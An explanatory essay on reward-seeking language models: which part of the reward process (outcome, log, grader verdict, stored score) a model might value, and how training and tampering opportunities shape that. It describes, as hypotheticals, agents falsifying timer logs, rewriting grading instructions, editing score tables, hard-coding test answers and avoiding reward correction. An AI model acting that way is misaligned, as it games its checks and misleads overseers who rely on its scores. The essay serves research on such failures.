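# Which part of the reward process a reward-seeking model values, and how it would then behave

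## The parts of the reward process and what it means to value one

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer program by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score is usually called the reward. AI companies apply this training to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, after the models have first learned to predict text. Some researchers worry that a model trained this way could come to care about the scoring instead of the task, and would then do good work only while that remained the easiest way to score well. To produce a score, something records what the model did, a person or a program judges the record, and a computer stores the judgement as a number. A model could care about any of these steps, and its behaviour would begin to depend on which one once it had the chance to interfere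 with them.

### How a reward changes a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. During reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, usually several times, and the training algorithm shifts the weights to make the attempts that received more reward more probable.

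The simplest algorithms of this sort, policy-gradient methods, reinforce each action in proportion to its return, which is the sum of the rewards from that step onwards:

G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The probability that a model with weights θ gives to action a_t in situation s_t is π_θ(a_t | s_t). The change in the weights is proportional to the sum, over all steps, of G_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t). The gradient gives the direction that makes the action more likely, and the return G_t sets how far the weights move.

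Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) points out that developers of language models normally give a single reward at the end of the task. Without discounting, every token in an attempt therefore has the same return. Suppose two attempts score 0.8 and 0.2, and the algorithm first subtracts their average, 0.5, as many algorithms do. Every token of the first attempt then gets a push of +0.3 and every token of the second a push of −0.3, whether or not that token affected the result. The calculation doesn't include the task itself, so what the developers wanted affects the weights only through the reward.

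This pressure covers a limited stretch of behaviour, the episode. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether models might fake good values during training to gain power later, Joe Carlsmith (2023) defines an episode roughly as a unit of time such that training does not actively penalise a model for ignoring everything that happens after it. He warns that this need not match what developers casually call an episode, such as one game of chess, and that finding its true length requires looking closely at how the updates work. Redwood Research describes an episode as the set of actions that share a reward. A model's confession to misconduct in earlier work is therefore its own episode if developers reward it separately, while several transcripts that jointly determine one reward all belong to the same episode.

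### From the outcome to the stored number

Suppose a coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands) is asked to speed up a program that takes 40 seconds to run. The agent rewrites part of the code, and the program now takes 10 seconds. A timer runs the new version and writes "10.0 seconds" to a log file. A reward model (a model trained to predict human judgements) reads the log and the agent's report of what it did, and rates the work 0.8 out of 1. A script writes 0.8 into a table. The trainer, the program that carries out the weight updates, reads the table and adjusts the agent's weights.

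The real change in the program's speed is the outcome. The log and the report are the sensor reading, which is the recorded evidence that the evaluator receives. The evaluator here is the reward model, but in other cases it might be a person or a simple checking program. Its judgement is the verdict, and the 0.8 in the table is the stored number. The reward process runs from the timer's recording to the number that the trainer uses. Copies of that number can differ. For example, Redwood Research imagines a bug that lets a model overwrite the reward used for the update while the logged reward stays low. Only the copy that the trainer reads counts as the stored number.

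While nobody interferes, these quantities rise and fall together. A faster program gives a shorter logged time, which leads to a better verdict and a higher number. Carlsmith expects them to correlate very tightly during training, so he generally lumps the parts together as "reward on the episode".

### Carlsmith's reward-on-the-episode seeker

Carlsmith defines a reward-on-the-episode seeker as a model that intrinsically values performing well by some part of the reward process on the current episode. To value something intrinsically is to pursue it for its own sake rather than for what it leads to. He is discussing models whose behaviour makes sense as making and carrying out plans, based on a picture of the world, in pursuit of objectives. Saying that such a model "values" the log means that its plans aim at the log, and implies nothing about feelings. Carlsmith also assumes that the model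 understands that it is in training and knows what the training will reward.

He compares such a model to an engineer who simply likes getting good performance reviews. A second engineer, who wants good reviews to get a raise and buy a nicer house, resembles an instrumental training-gamer, a model that seeks reward to achieve some further goal. A third engineer just wants to make good widgets, and gets good reviews because the company happens to review good widgets well. This engineer corresponds to a model that pursues the specified goal, the thing in the world that the reward process rewards when nobody tampers with it. In the coding example, the specified goal is roughly a faster program.

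The definition covers only reward within the episode, so it excludes a model that wants to maximise its reward over all time. Carlsmith would class such a model as a schemer if it played along with training to gain power later. Whether training produces reward-seekers at all is a separate question, and Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) is a standard source for doubts that it does.

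Carlsmith treats reward-on-the-episode seekers as one class, but he adds that they "might generalize in very different ways" depending on the component they care about. His examples are a model that tries to manipulate sensor readings, one that tries to manipulate human or reward-model evaluations, and one that tries to alter numbers in databases. He also mentions finer distinctions between actual, fixed and hypothetical rewards, then sets the whole matter aside and calls for empirical work on it. A reward-seeker's valued component is the part of the reward process that it cares about for its own sake. Two coding agents with different valued components could have identical training records and still behave differently once one of them found that it could write to the log file.

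### Where the process ends and the goal begins

The distinction between valuing the reward process and valuing the specified goal depends on a boundary that Carlsmith admits can quickly blur. He says the process starts at the sensors or, in set-ups without clear sensors, at some vague point where observation or evaluation is clearly happening. He identifies the specified goal counterfactually, by asking what would still be rewarded if the circumstances varied but the reward process stayed fixed. The answer depends on what one holds fixed, and he doubts that the idea of a single, privileged specified goal would survive much scrutiny.

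Unit tests show the difficulty. A unit test is a small program that runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks the output against the right answer. A "pass" is therefore both the sensor reading and the verdict. If we treat the tests as the evaluator and hold them fixed, code that merely recites the expected answers passes in every scenario, so the specified goal is "pass these tests", which no developer wanted. If we instead treat the tests as a fallible instrument for detecting correct code, the specified goal looks like "correct code", and reciting the answers is a way of getting a false reading from it. Carlsmith's definitions do not settle which description is right.

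The coding example has this problem too, although it was designed to keep the links separate by having the timer measure and a different model judge. The timer runs the program only on certain inputs, so the specified goal could be either a fast program or a program that is fast on those inputs. An agent that stores the answers to those inputs in advance could achieve the second without achieving the first.

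### Gao's four kinds of interference

Storing the answers in advance is reward hacking, which here means getting high reward in a way the designers did not intend, whatever the motive. It involves no tampering, since the timer, the reward model and the table all still work as built. Leo Gao's *Clarifying wireheading terminology* (2022) gives a short list that distinguishes such cases, and Carlsmith's breakdown of the reward process refers to it.

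Gao's first category is specification gaming, in which the agent arranges the world so that the reward function gives a high value that its creators did not intend. The reward function is whatever turns information about the world into a reward; in the coding example, it is the reward model. Gao uses "reward hacking" only for this category, which is narrower than the use here. The stored answers belong in this category. A report worded to get an over-generous rating from the reward model also fits most naturally in it, because the agent exploits a weakness in the evaluator without changing it.

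In reward function input tampering, the agent gives the reward function the input it would receive if things had gone well. Examples are editing the log to read "1.0 seconds" and slowing the clock that the timer uses. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines input tampering more precisely as pushing the relationship between the relevant facts and the observation outside its intended range. A robot is allowed to change what its camera shows by turning its head, but holding a picture in front of the lens is tampering, even though the camera still accurately shows what is in front of it.

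In reward function tampering, the agent changes the reward function, for instance by rewriting the reward model's grading instructions. Gao distinguishes this from changing the agent's own goal, since a trained model's goal may differ from its reward function. Gao uses "wireheading" only for direct tampering with the reward signal on its way into the training algorithm, as when the agent writes 1.0 into the table. The word is a reference to experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains kept pressing a button for stimulation and forgot to eat. Everitt and colleagues use the word more loosely, for tampering with either the reward function's code or its output.

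| Link | In the coding example | What a model that values it wants | Interference there, in Gao's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The program's real speed | A faster program | None; specification gaming leaves the process unaltered |
| Sensor reading | Timer log and agent's report | A log that shows a short time | Reward function input tampering |
| Verdict | The reward model's rating | A high rating | Reward function tampering |
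| Stored number | The score in the table | A high score in the table | Wireheading |

Gao describes specification gaming as caring about the real world in the wrong way, and the other three as ways of not caring about it. He also notes that an agent can change the reward function or the signal only if it is part of the same environment as its reward process. A coding agent with a command line, running on the machine that holds the table, may well be able to do this, while a chess program that can only choose moves cannot.

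Gao's categories classify what an agent does, so the last two columns of the table can't be used to infer its motives from its actions. An agent that falsifies the timer log has committed input tampering whether it values the log, the verdict or the score.

### The upstream rule

Suppose the coding agent can write to the log, the reward model's instructions and the table. If it values a log that shows a short time, it can speed up the program or falsify the log. Changing 0.8 to 1.0 in the table would not help, because the log would still read 10.0 seconds. If it values the verdict, it can use either of those methods or rewrite the grading instructions, but changing the table would still not help. If it values the stored number, it can use any of these methods or write 1.0 in the table directly. Falsifying the log, for example, could raise the number because a shorter time should bring a better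 verdict, which the script will copy into the table.

In general, a model that values one link can gain by interfering at that link or any earlier one, but it gains nothing by interfering at a later link unless later links feed back into earlier ones.

A theorem about causal diagrams makes this precise. Draw an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly influences:

D → O → S → V → N

D is the agent's decision, O the outcome, S the sensor reading, V the verdict and N the stored number. Add arrows from D straight to S, V or N wherever the agent has direct access. Then attach a utility node U, standing for what the agent is trying to maximise, to the valued component. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, say that the agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, under every optimal policy,

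E[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E[U | pa]

for some decision d. The symbol pa stands for what the agent knows when it decides. U_{X_d} is the utility that would result if X took the value that d would have given it, while everything else followed from the agent's actual decision. The inequality therefore asks whether controlling X, taken by itself, would make any difference to the agent. They prove that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive if and only if some directed path runs from D through X to U.

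The rule needs only half of the proof. If no path leads from D to X, the decision cannot change X. If no path leads from X to U, changing X cannot change the utility, as *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) points out. In either case, the two expectations are equal. If U is attached to S, paths from D to U pass through O and S but not through V or N, even if the agent has write access to the table. If U is attached to N instead, all four variables lie on a path from D to U.

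Everitt and colleagues give a small example in their paper on reward tampering. An agent on a grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks, and certain tiles let the agent switch the reward for each object between −1 and +1. An optimal agent that maximises the reward it receives sets both values to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. It values the reward and tampers with the function that produces it, but it still does a good deal of physical work because the reward continues to depend on what is in the goal area.

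The rule is more reliable for ruling out incentives than for predicting them. An arrow means only that one thing can influence another, so Everitt and colleagues use their diagrams to show that an incentive is absent, never that one is present. If the reward model didn't use the timer log, an agent that values the verdict would gain nothing by falsifying the log. The diagrams also don't show the relative strength of incentives, so they can't be used to predict whether an agent that values the stored number would tamper with the table or the log. That would presumably depend on which was easier to reach and less likely to be noticed.

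An agent that values the log and falsifies it will usually also raise the number stored in the table, without aiming to. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally defines intention so that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome lies on a path from its decision to its utility. By that definition, the higher number is a side effect. What a model chooses to interfere with is therefore better evidence of which component it values than what ends up changed. The strength of this evidence depends on where the model interferes. A model that falsifies the log might value the log, the verdict or the number. But if an agent edits the table directly when it could see that only the coming weight update depended on the table, that is hard to explain if it values only the log.

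The proviso about feedback matters in practice. Suppose the testing software reruns the timer and overwrites the log whenever the table shows a score below 0.9. An agent that cares only about the log, and has put a false time in it, now has a reason to raise the score, because a low score would cause the false time to be overwritten. In the diagram, this adds a path from N to a later sensor reading.

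Training is the same kind of loop. The stored number changes the weights, the weights change later behaviour, and later behaviour changes later readings. This normally happens too late to matter to a reward-on-the-episode seeker, but it would matter if updates arrived in the middle of a long episode. Everitt and colleagues consider a version of this loop in the grid world, where an agent judges all future states by its current reward function and so gains nothing directly from what a later function rewards. If the agent takes its own future behaviour into account, it still avoids the user who would correct the reward function and keeps gathering rocks, because the corrected function would make its later self pursue diamonds.

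The description of what the model values can also introduce feedback, in a less obvious way. A model that values "a log that the reward model would rate highly" could gain by altering the reward model, because the reward model is part of its goal. This holds even though, on the chain as drawn, the reward model acts only after the log is written. If the model instead values "a log that shows a short time", no change to the reward model can affect whether a log meets that standard.

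## Why training leaves open which part a model values

The table below gives four hypothetical attempts to speed up the 40-second program from the coding example. None of them involves tampering. For simplicity, the reward model starts at 1 and subtracts 0.02 for each second recorded in the log.

| Attempt | Real running time | Timer log | Rating | Number in the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: changes nothing that matters | 40 s | 40.0 s | 0.2 | 0.2 |
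| B: removes a repeated calculation | 25 s | 25.0 s | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C: uses a better algorithm | 10 s | 10.0 s | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| D: also runs parts in parallel | 5 s | 5.0 s | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Attempt D is the best in every column, so a model capable of it would choose it whether it valued a fast program, a short logged time, a high rating or a high number. The attempt receives 0.9 and the average is 0.6, so each of its tokens gets a push of +0.3, whichever of these the model valued.

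Many models write out reasoning before they act, and those tokens get the push too. If the model reasoned in attempt D about pleasing the grader, training makes such reasoning more likely. But if it had reasoned about users stuck waiting for a slow program, and then written the same code, that reasoning would have got the same push. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026), from the AI safety research group Geodesic, points out that reward functions generally depend on neither a model's internal workings nor its written reasoning. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) adds that if only one behaviour earns the most reward, every motivation that earns the most reward produces that behaviour in training.

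### Episodes that separate the goals

An episode favours one of these goals over another only if the two lead to different actions and those actions earn different rewards. The model must also know enough about its situation to see the difference. A faulty measurement is not enough on its own. If the timer sticks and logs 5.0 seconds for every attempt, every attempt scores the average of 0.9, so training makes no token more or less likely. If it sticks at random, the rewards become noisier, but no goal earns more than another on average.

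Suppose honest work would produce a program that runs in 25 seconds and scores 0.5, while undetected tampering would raise the score to 0.9. The next table shows what a model with each goal would earn if it tampered whenever that served its goal.

| What the agent can alter | Values real speed | Values the log | Values the verdict | Values the stored number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
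| The timer log | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The grading instructions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The score table | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The rows follow from the upstream rule, under which a model gains from interfering at the link it values or any earlier one. In every row, a goal later in the chain earns at least as much reward as an earlier one, so undetected tampering can only push training towards the later links, though perhaps not very far. An editable log can push training towards the three reward-seeking goals over real speed, but not towards any one of the three over the others.

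If developers catch the tampering and make sure that the trainer reads a 0, honest work earns more than tampering. But a model that values the stored number and expects the check will also leave the table alone and earn its 0.5, so the penalty does not necessarily favour the earlier goals. It acts against models that misjudge the risk of detection, and these may not be the ones that value the number.

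An episode that separates two goals may also change the model's beliefs without changing its goals. Suppose a unit test contains a mistake, and a model that wants to help its developers loses reward because it refuses to write the wrong answer into the code. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) suggests that training might teach this model that the developers like hard-coded answers, rather than make it want to cheat on tests. Such a model would stop hard-coding answers once the developers convinced it that they didn't want them, whereas a model that had come to value passing tests would not.

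### Cohen, Hutter and Osborne on the message and its referent

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, treat a similar ambiguity as a problem of inference. They analyse an idealised agent that learns about its goal from its observations. It learns from experience how its actions affect the reward it receives, then picks the actions it expects to bring the most reward. To do this, it has to form some view of what the reward depends on.

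Michael Cohen explains their main example in a Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In it, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. The box removes the difficulty of measuring what we want, but somebody still has to get the number to the agent. They point a camera at the box, run character recognition on the image, and feed the result to the agent as its reward.

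The agent can now entertain two hypotheses. On H_box, the reward is the number on the box. On H_cam, it is the number in the camera's image. Bayes's rule gives the odds between them after a series of rewards r_1, r_2 and so on:

P(H_cam | data) / P(H_box | data) = P(H_cam) / P(H_box) × ∏ P(r_t | H_cam) / P(r_t | H_box)

While the camera has a clear view of the box, both hypotheses predict every reward equally well, so each factor in the product is 1 and the agent's odds don't change. Suppose the agent then holds a sheet of paper marked "1" in front of the lens while the box shows 0.4. H_box predicts a reward of 0.4 and H_cam predicts 1. The software reads the image, so the reward is 1 and the odds shift towards H_cam.

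No version of this test could give the opposite result, because the reward reaches the agent only through the camera. The same reasoning applies to the next step, where software extracts a number from the image. Cohen and colleagues call the reward the "message" and whatever it is meant to indicate the "referent". The agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied us, and "no observation can refute that".

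Cohen argues in the interview that telling the agent in words to make the world better would not avoid the problem, because nobody knows how to turn a string of text, together with the agent's actions and observations, into a program that chooses actions as the text describes. Language models weaken this argument, since they do act on written instructions. But when developers then train them by reinforcement learning, a number again determines how the weights change, and the ambiguity returns.

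*The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article about the paper for general readers in The Conversation, claims that the conclusion extends to any reinforcement learning agent that can intervene in its own feedback, "subject to a handful of plausible assumptions". The argument above needs at least four assumptions. The agent must be able to think of H_cam; it must not start out with overwhelming odds in favour of H_box; it must expect to lose little enough by trying the sheet of paper for the information to be worth it; and some available action must change what the camera shows. If training had left an agent with odds of a billion to one for H_box, it might never run the test.

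The article also describes an agent that never stops trying to raise the probability that the camera will show a 1 forever, and that competes with us for energy to protect the camera. This behavior depends on the agent caring about rewards indefinitely. A reward-on-the-episode seeker cares about them only until the episode ends, and this kind of myopia is one of the remedies Cohen and colleagues discuss.

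The idealised agent is designed to pursue reward and weigh hypotheses about it. A language model trained by policy gradients isn't designed to do either, but the mathematics is closely parallel, with motivations in place of hypotheses. If two motivations earn the same reward, training doesn't favour either, so the outcome depends on what favoured one of them beforehand.

### What could break the tie

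The behavioural selection model treats training as a process that selects among cognitive patterns, which are computations inside an AI model that influence its actions. One way to measure a pattern's influence is to remove it and see how much the probabilities of the model's actions change. Training selects a pattern when it increases the pattern's influence. A motivation for X is a pattern that favours actions the model expects to lead to X. This definition describes behaviour and does not imply that the network contains a separate part corresponding to a desire.

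To predict which motivations training will favour, one can diagram the consequences of a model's actions and ask how far pursuing each consequence would help the motivation behind it keep its influence once the model is in use. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* applies this method to two copies of a reward, one in the developers' log files and one that the trainer uses. Training strengthens a motivation to get a high number in the log files if the model can only do so by passing tests, because passing tests raises both copies. Editing only the log files doesn't strengthen the motivation, because the trainer's copy stays the same. How strongly training favours a motivation can therefore depend on what the model is able to access.

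In this simplified picture, actions affect the weights only through the stored number that the trainer reads as reward. A model that maximises this number can't do better by aiming at something else, whereas a model that aims at real speed or a short logged time will sometimes miss available reward. This is a reason to expect a model to value the stored number. But Redwood Research argues that reward isn't special among the goals close to selection. A model might care only about the return on its current action, which is closer to the update than reward on the episode is, or it might care about being deployed. When a single reward arrives at the end of the episode, a model that cares about the return on each action behaves exactly like one that cares about reward on the episode.

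Closeness also has an effect only when the links don't match. If no model ever gets write access to the score table, and the script always copies ratings correctly, the verdict predicts the update just as well as the stored number does. Developers also test models before release and retrain or discard those that misbehave. A model that takes an obvious opportunity to edit its score may do well in training but fail these tests.

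**Simplicity.** Training can strengthen a widely applicable motivation in more tasks than a narrow one. A goal about timer logs helps only in tasks with a timer. If the model also writes essays scored by a reward model and solves maths problems checked by a program, all three settings involve some kind of verdict and a stored number. Varied training should therefore favour the verdict or the number over any particular sensor reading. But developers might use only a handful of reward functions, and the model could then do equally well with a separate motivation for each.

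Values at the other end of the chain have an advantage because they require less reasoning. A model that values the stored number must work out that a faster program gives a shorter logged time, which gives a better rating, which gives a higher number, while a model that values speed can start directly on the code. Redwood Research makes a similar argument against schemers, which have to work out repeatedly that seeking reward serves some distant goal. In the coding example, the chain is so short that the difference in reasoning may be small, and a model could learn a shortcut such as "fast programs score well" without changing what it ultimately values.

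**What pretraining makes salient.** Before reinforcement learning, a language model learns from texts in which people often seek approval, good marks and praise, but seldom care about a value in a table for its own sake. This probably makes approval an easier concept to build a goal around, and so makes the model more likely to value the verdict, although texts about artificial intelligence also describe agents that seize their own reward signal. According to the behavioural selection account, the developers' intended goals will also start with an advantage if developers make them salient, for instance in a written specification of how the model should behave.

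Geodesic shows how much the starting point can matter. Its toy model gives option i a probability p_i proportional to e^{θ_i}, and training changes θ_i at the rate

dθ_i/dt = p_i (R_i − R̄)

Here R_i is the expected reward of option i and R̄ is the current average. The factor p_i is there because training can reinforce only what the model actually tries. If options 1 and 2 earn the same reward R, subtracting one equation from the other gives

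d/dt ln(p_1/p_2) = (p_1 − p_2)(R − R̄)

When two options both earn reward R, the one that starts out more likely pulls further ahead as long as some worse option keeps the average reward below R. If the two start out equally likely and the algorithm learns from small samples, chance in the first few steps can decide which one takes over.

In one simulation, Geodesic gives a model three patterns of cognition. One fails the task, while an aligned and a misaligned pattern succeed equally often in training and behave differently on new tasks. Runs that start with different mixtures of the patterns have identical learning curves, but only the run that began with more of the aligned pattern behaves well on the new tasks. Geodesic also cites Barzdukas and colleagues (2026), who fine-tuned language models to mix several such policies and found that reinforcement learning could produce similar dynamics.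 Because those models were constructed artificially, the result shows that the effect can occur in a language model, but not how strong it is in ordinary training.

### A toy calculation of how much divergence is enough

Suppose a motivation to raise the stored number starts out one-hundredth as likely as a motivation to please the evaluator. The toy calculation below shows how often the stored-number motivation must earn more reward before it catches up. Its units of training do not correspond to any real number of steps.

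Let L be the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of the stored-number motivation, and let δ be the average extra reward per episode that it earns. Assume that the log-odds change at the rate of this difference:

dL/dt = δ

Evolutionary biologists use the same rule, the replicator equation, for two types that reproduce at different rates. L starts at −ln 100, or about −4.6, and reaches even odds, L = 0, after a time of ln(100)/δ.

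Under this rule, a small flaw in the reward process eventually outweighs a large initial preference. If the stored-number motivation earns 1 more in 0.1% of episodes and the same in the rest, δ is 0.001 and the time is about 4,600 units. If it earns 1 more in 1% of episodes, the time is about 460 units. The time depends on the logarithm of the starting odds, so raising them from 100:1 to 10,000:1 only doubles it.

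Geodesic's equation gives the initial preference much more weight. With only these two motivations in play, it implies

dL/dt = 2pqδ

where p and q are their probabilities. At 100 to 1, the factor 2pq is about 0.02, so the rarer motivation begins to catch up at about a fiftieth of the earlier speed. Integrating up to even odds gives a time of about 54.6/δ, which is roughly 54,600 units for a difference in 0.1% of episodes and 5,460 for 1%. Starting at 10,000 to 1 would now multiply the time by about ninety.

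Geodesic found the same pattern in another simulation, where a model can solve 80% of its tasks honestly but a hack always works. The model learns the hack if both options start out equally likely, but if the hack starts out rare enough, the model learns honest work first and turns to the hack only after much more training. In the continuous version of the toy model, the option with the higher reward always wins eventually, but real training may stop before then. Real training also relies on samples, so a model may never try an unlikely option. The behavioural selection account suggests that this is why many current models finish training without learning certain hacks. An initial preference for approval over a value in a table could therefore last through training if chances to alter the table are rare and the model seldom takes them.

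### The objection that models need not want reward

The argument so far has assumed that some part of the reward process is a plausible goal for a model. Turner's 2022 essay disputes the usual reason for this assumption. It argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and that nothing in this process makes the model pursue reward. For example, a cleaning robot might acquire a circuit that makes it grab rubbish whenever rubbish appears near the centre of its view. Training can keep strengthening this circuit without the robot ever representing reward.

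A related objection is that a language model normally never observes its score, which only alters the weights afterwards. In this respect, training is more like breeding dogs than giving a dog biscuits. In one video game experiment, the rewarded coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran right. Going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin, and neither goal involves wanting reward.

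One reply is that a training algorithm that does not itself pursue reward can still produce a network that does. Suppose a network with no input must choose between two levers, and only the left one pays. It learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it after someone swaps the payouts. But if the same algorithm trains a network that has memory and observes its past rewards, and the payouts are swapped many times during training, that network learns to follow the reward by changing levers after a few failures. It does this even when its weights no longer change.

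Another reply is that a language model can know about its score without observing it, because it has read about how companies train language models. The behavioural selection account requires only that reasoning about the score sometimes leads to better-scoring actions, since training will then strengthen that reasoning.

The reasoning does have to occur first, though, and training's small steps may not reach a motivation that would earn high reward. A model that gets caught at a crude hack early on might never try the subtler version that would have gone unnoticed. If training depends this heavily on its history, the account won't be much help in predicting motivations, according to its own discussion. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* identifies another gap, the effect of a model's own reflection on what it wants, and says this might turn out to be the dominant cause.

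Turner's objection shows that training a model on reward doesn't imply that the model wants reward, but it does not rule out reward-seekers. The objection applies more strongly to some components of the reward process than to others. The network with the levers could follow the reward because it observed past payouts. A coding agent usually observes the timer log or the test output while it works, so training can directly strengthen computations that respond to them. It normally doesn't see its rating or the score table. A goal about the stored number would have to come from the model's general knowledge of training, so it is the least likely of the three to develop from simple reinforced habits.

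### Meinke's model of when reward-seeking emerges

Alexander Meinke's *Physics of RL* (2026) asks under what conditions training would turn a model that rarely thinks about reward into one that habitually does. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that do not. In training environment i, meaning one kind of task with its own scoring, the expected reward is

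R_i = p_i s_i + (1 − p_i) l_i

The symbol p_i is the probability that an attempt involves reasoning about reward. The average score of such attempts is s_i, the "reward-seeking skill", and the average score of the rest is l_i, the "local skill". Meinke writes each of these quantities as a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that keeps it between 0 and 1. If p_i = 1/(1 + e^{−z}), then the expected reward rises with z at the rate

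p_i (1 − p_i)(s_i − l_i)

Training therefore makes reasoning about reward more common when it brings higher scores, but slowly at first if such reasoning is rare. Reward-seeking and the local skill both improve with use. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win because it starts with a higher score and the local skill doesn't catch up quickly enough. It can also win when both start with the same score, if reward-seeking improves much faster.

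Adding environments changes the balance, because progress in one can carry over to others. A trick for speeding up programs may not help with writing essays, while asking what the grader will look for could help with both. Meinke hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. In simulations with between 1 and 10,000 environments, reward-seeking takes over beyond a critical number of environments, provided that it scores better on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills do. The rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the higher this critical number is, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

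The result depends on strong assumptions, several of which Meinke calls unrealistic:

- Every attempt either is or is not reward-seeking, with nothing in between.
- Either kind of attempt can in principle reach a perfect score.
- The model trains on all environments at once, and the benefits carried over from different environments simply add up.
- Getting better at a task without thinking about reward does not help attempts that do involve thinking about reward.

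The last of these assumptions is hard to accept in the coding example, where a model seeking a high score still needs to be able to make a program faster. Meinke says that letting local skill help the reward-seeking attempts would make reward-seeking easier to reach. A reader of the essay drew nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that if reward-seeking depends on local skill, a model has little reason to do the extra reasoning. The equation has no term for the effort that reasoning takes. Meinke proposes testing the assumptions with experiments on small language models, and mentions that reasoning about reward has already emerged in his group's earlier work. Measuring that reasoning during training is a separate problem.

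Meinke's definition of a reward-seeker is also broader than Carlsmith's, since it includes models that want reward as a means to something else. Meinke says in the comments that the mathematical model doesn't specify how a reward-seeker conceives of reward. The reward-seeker might reason about what the grader wants, what will update its weights, or what number is in a particular memory location. The equation combines all of these in a single probability, p_i. Applying it to valued components would require splitting p_i into separate probabilities for the sensor reading, the verdict and the stored number, each with its own skill. In episodes without tampering, a model equally skilled at pursuing each of the three would earn the same reward whichever it pursued, so under the equation training would not favour any of them.

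## Models that value sensor readings

Suppose training has made the coding agent value a timer log that shows a short time. The agent has written a program that takes 10 seconds, and it can edit the log. Changing "10.0 seconds" to "0.0 seconds" fully achieves what it values, even though no program can finish in 0 seconds and a careful reward model might rate such a log 0. An agent that values the rating would enter a time that the reward model would accept as plausible, such as 4.0 seconds. An implausible entry is therefore some evidence that a model values the reading rather than the rating. The evidence is weak because a model that expected someone to restore the log before the episode ended would also want a plausible entry.

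The agent would also be indifferent to its score in other cases. It would have no reason to write a flattering report, unless it counted the report as part of the reading. If the developers announced that they would ignore the timer on the next task and judge the code by reviewing it themselves, the agent would still try to get a short time into the log.

### Instruments and what they measure

An agent that values "a log that shows a short time" might care about one particular file on one machine, any timer log, or the running time that timers measure. Stuart Armstrong's essay *Defining AI wireheading* discusses cases that help distinguish these possibilities.

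Armstrong imagines an AI that controls the weather and is rewarded for increasing air pressure. It could take over the world's barometers and set them to record high pressure, build a small dome around each barometer and pump in extra air, or fill the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, which would raise the pressure everywhere. Armstrong counts the first two as wireheading, a word he uses more broadly than Gao does. He says an agent wireheads if it manipulates a narrow measurement channel instead of moving towards the goal, and the channel then fails to measure the goal. A barometer and the air around it are narrow because they are tiny compared with the atmosphere. Adding carbon dioxide is a different kind of failure, because it does increase air pressure, though in a way nobody wanted.

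The barometers inside the domes still work correctly, since the pressure beside them is high. A comment on the essay describes an agent that wants high pressure near all barometers. This agent might build domes, or it might destroy all but one of the barometers and drop that one into the core of Jupiter. The table extends this to three goals, assuming that the barometer on Jupiter survives.

| Action | Wants today's barometers to read high | Wants every barometer that exists to read high | Wants high pressure in the atmosphere |
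|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the barometers to read high | Gains | Gains | Gains nothing |
| Builds domes around them | Gains | Gains | Gains almost nothing |
| Destroys all but one and drops that one into Jupiter | Loses | Gains | Gains nothing |
| Fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide | Gains | Gains | Gains |

In the coding example, pausing every other job on the machine while the timer runs would be equivalent to a dome. The program does finish sooner, and the timer reading is accurate, but users don't benefit. A program that runs faster everywhere because it skips part of the calculation would be equivalent to the carbon dioxide. An agent that cares about one particular log file would protect that file and ignore a second timer. An agent that cares about timer logs in general could satisfy itself by timing an empty program.

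Ordinary training can distinguish between some of these goals without tampering. If every episode creates a new log on a different machine, a goal about one particular file gives the model no reason to do well in later episodes. Training would then favour a goal about timer logs in general, or about "the log for this task". If the developers used the same machine and file throughout, a model with a goal about that file would perform equally well.

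Armstrong points out that the domes could grow and merge until one dome covered the planet, so no sharp line separates wireheading from achieving the goal. Another commenter replies that no reasonably simple goal would lead an agent to build medium-sized domes. The actions can therefore blend into each other even if the goals behind them are quite distinct.

### Fake diamonds on the lens

Everitt and colleagues describe the link between the world and the reading with a function:

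O_t = O(S_t; Θ^O_t)

S_t is the state of the world at time t, including the features that matter to the task, and O_t is the reading. The parameter Θ^O_t describes how those features produce the reading. Suppose the log shows k times the real running time. A correct clock has k = 1, and the developers might tolerate anything from 0.98 to 1.02. An agent that cuts the program's running time from 10 seconds to 5 changes S. An agent that slows the clock until k = 0.1 changes Θ^O, and the log then shows 1.0 seconds for the 10-second program. In this notation, input tampering moves Θ^O outside its intended range.

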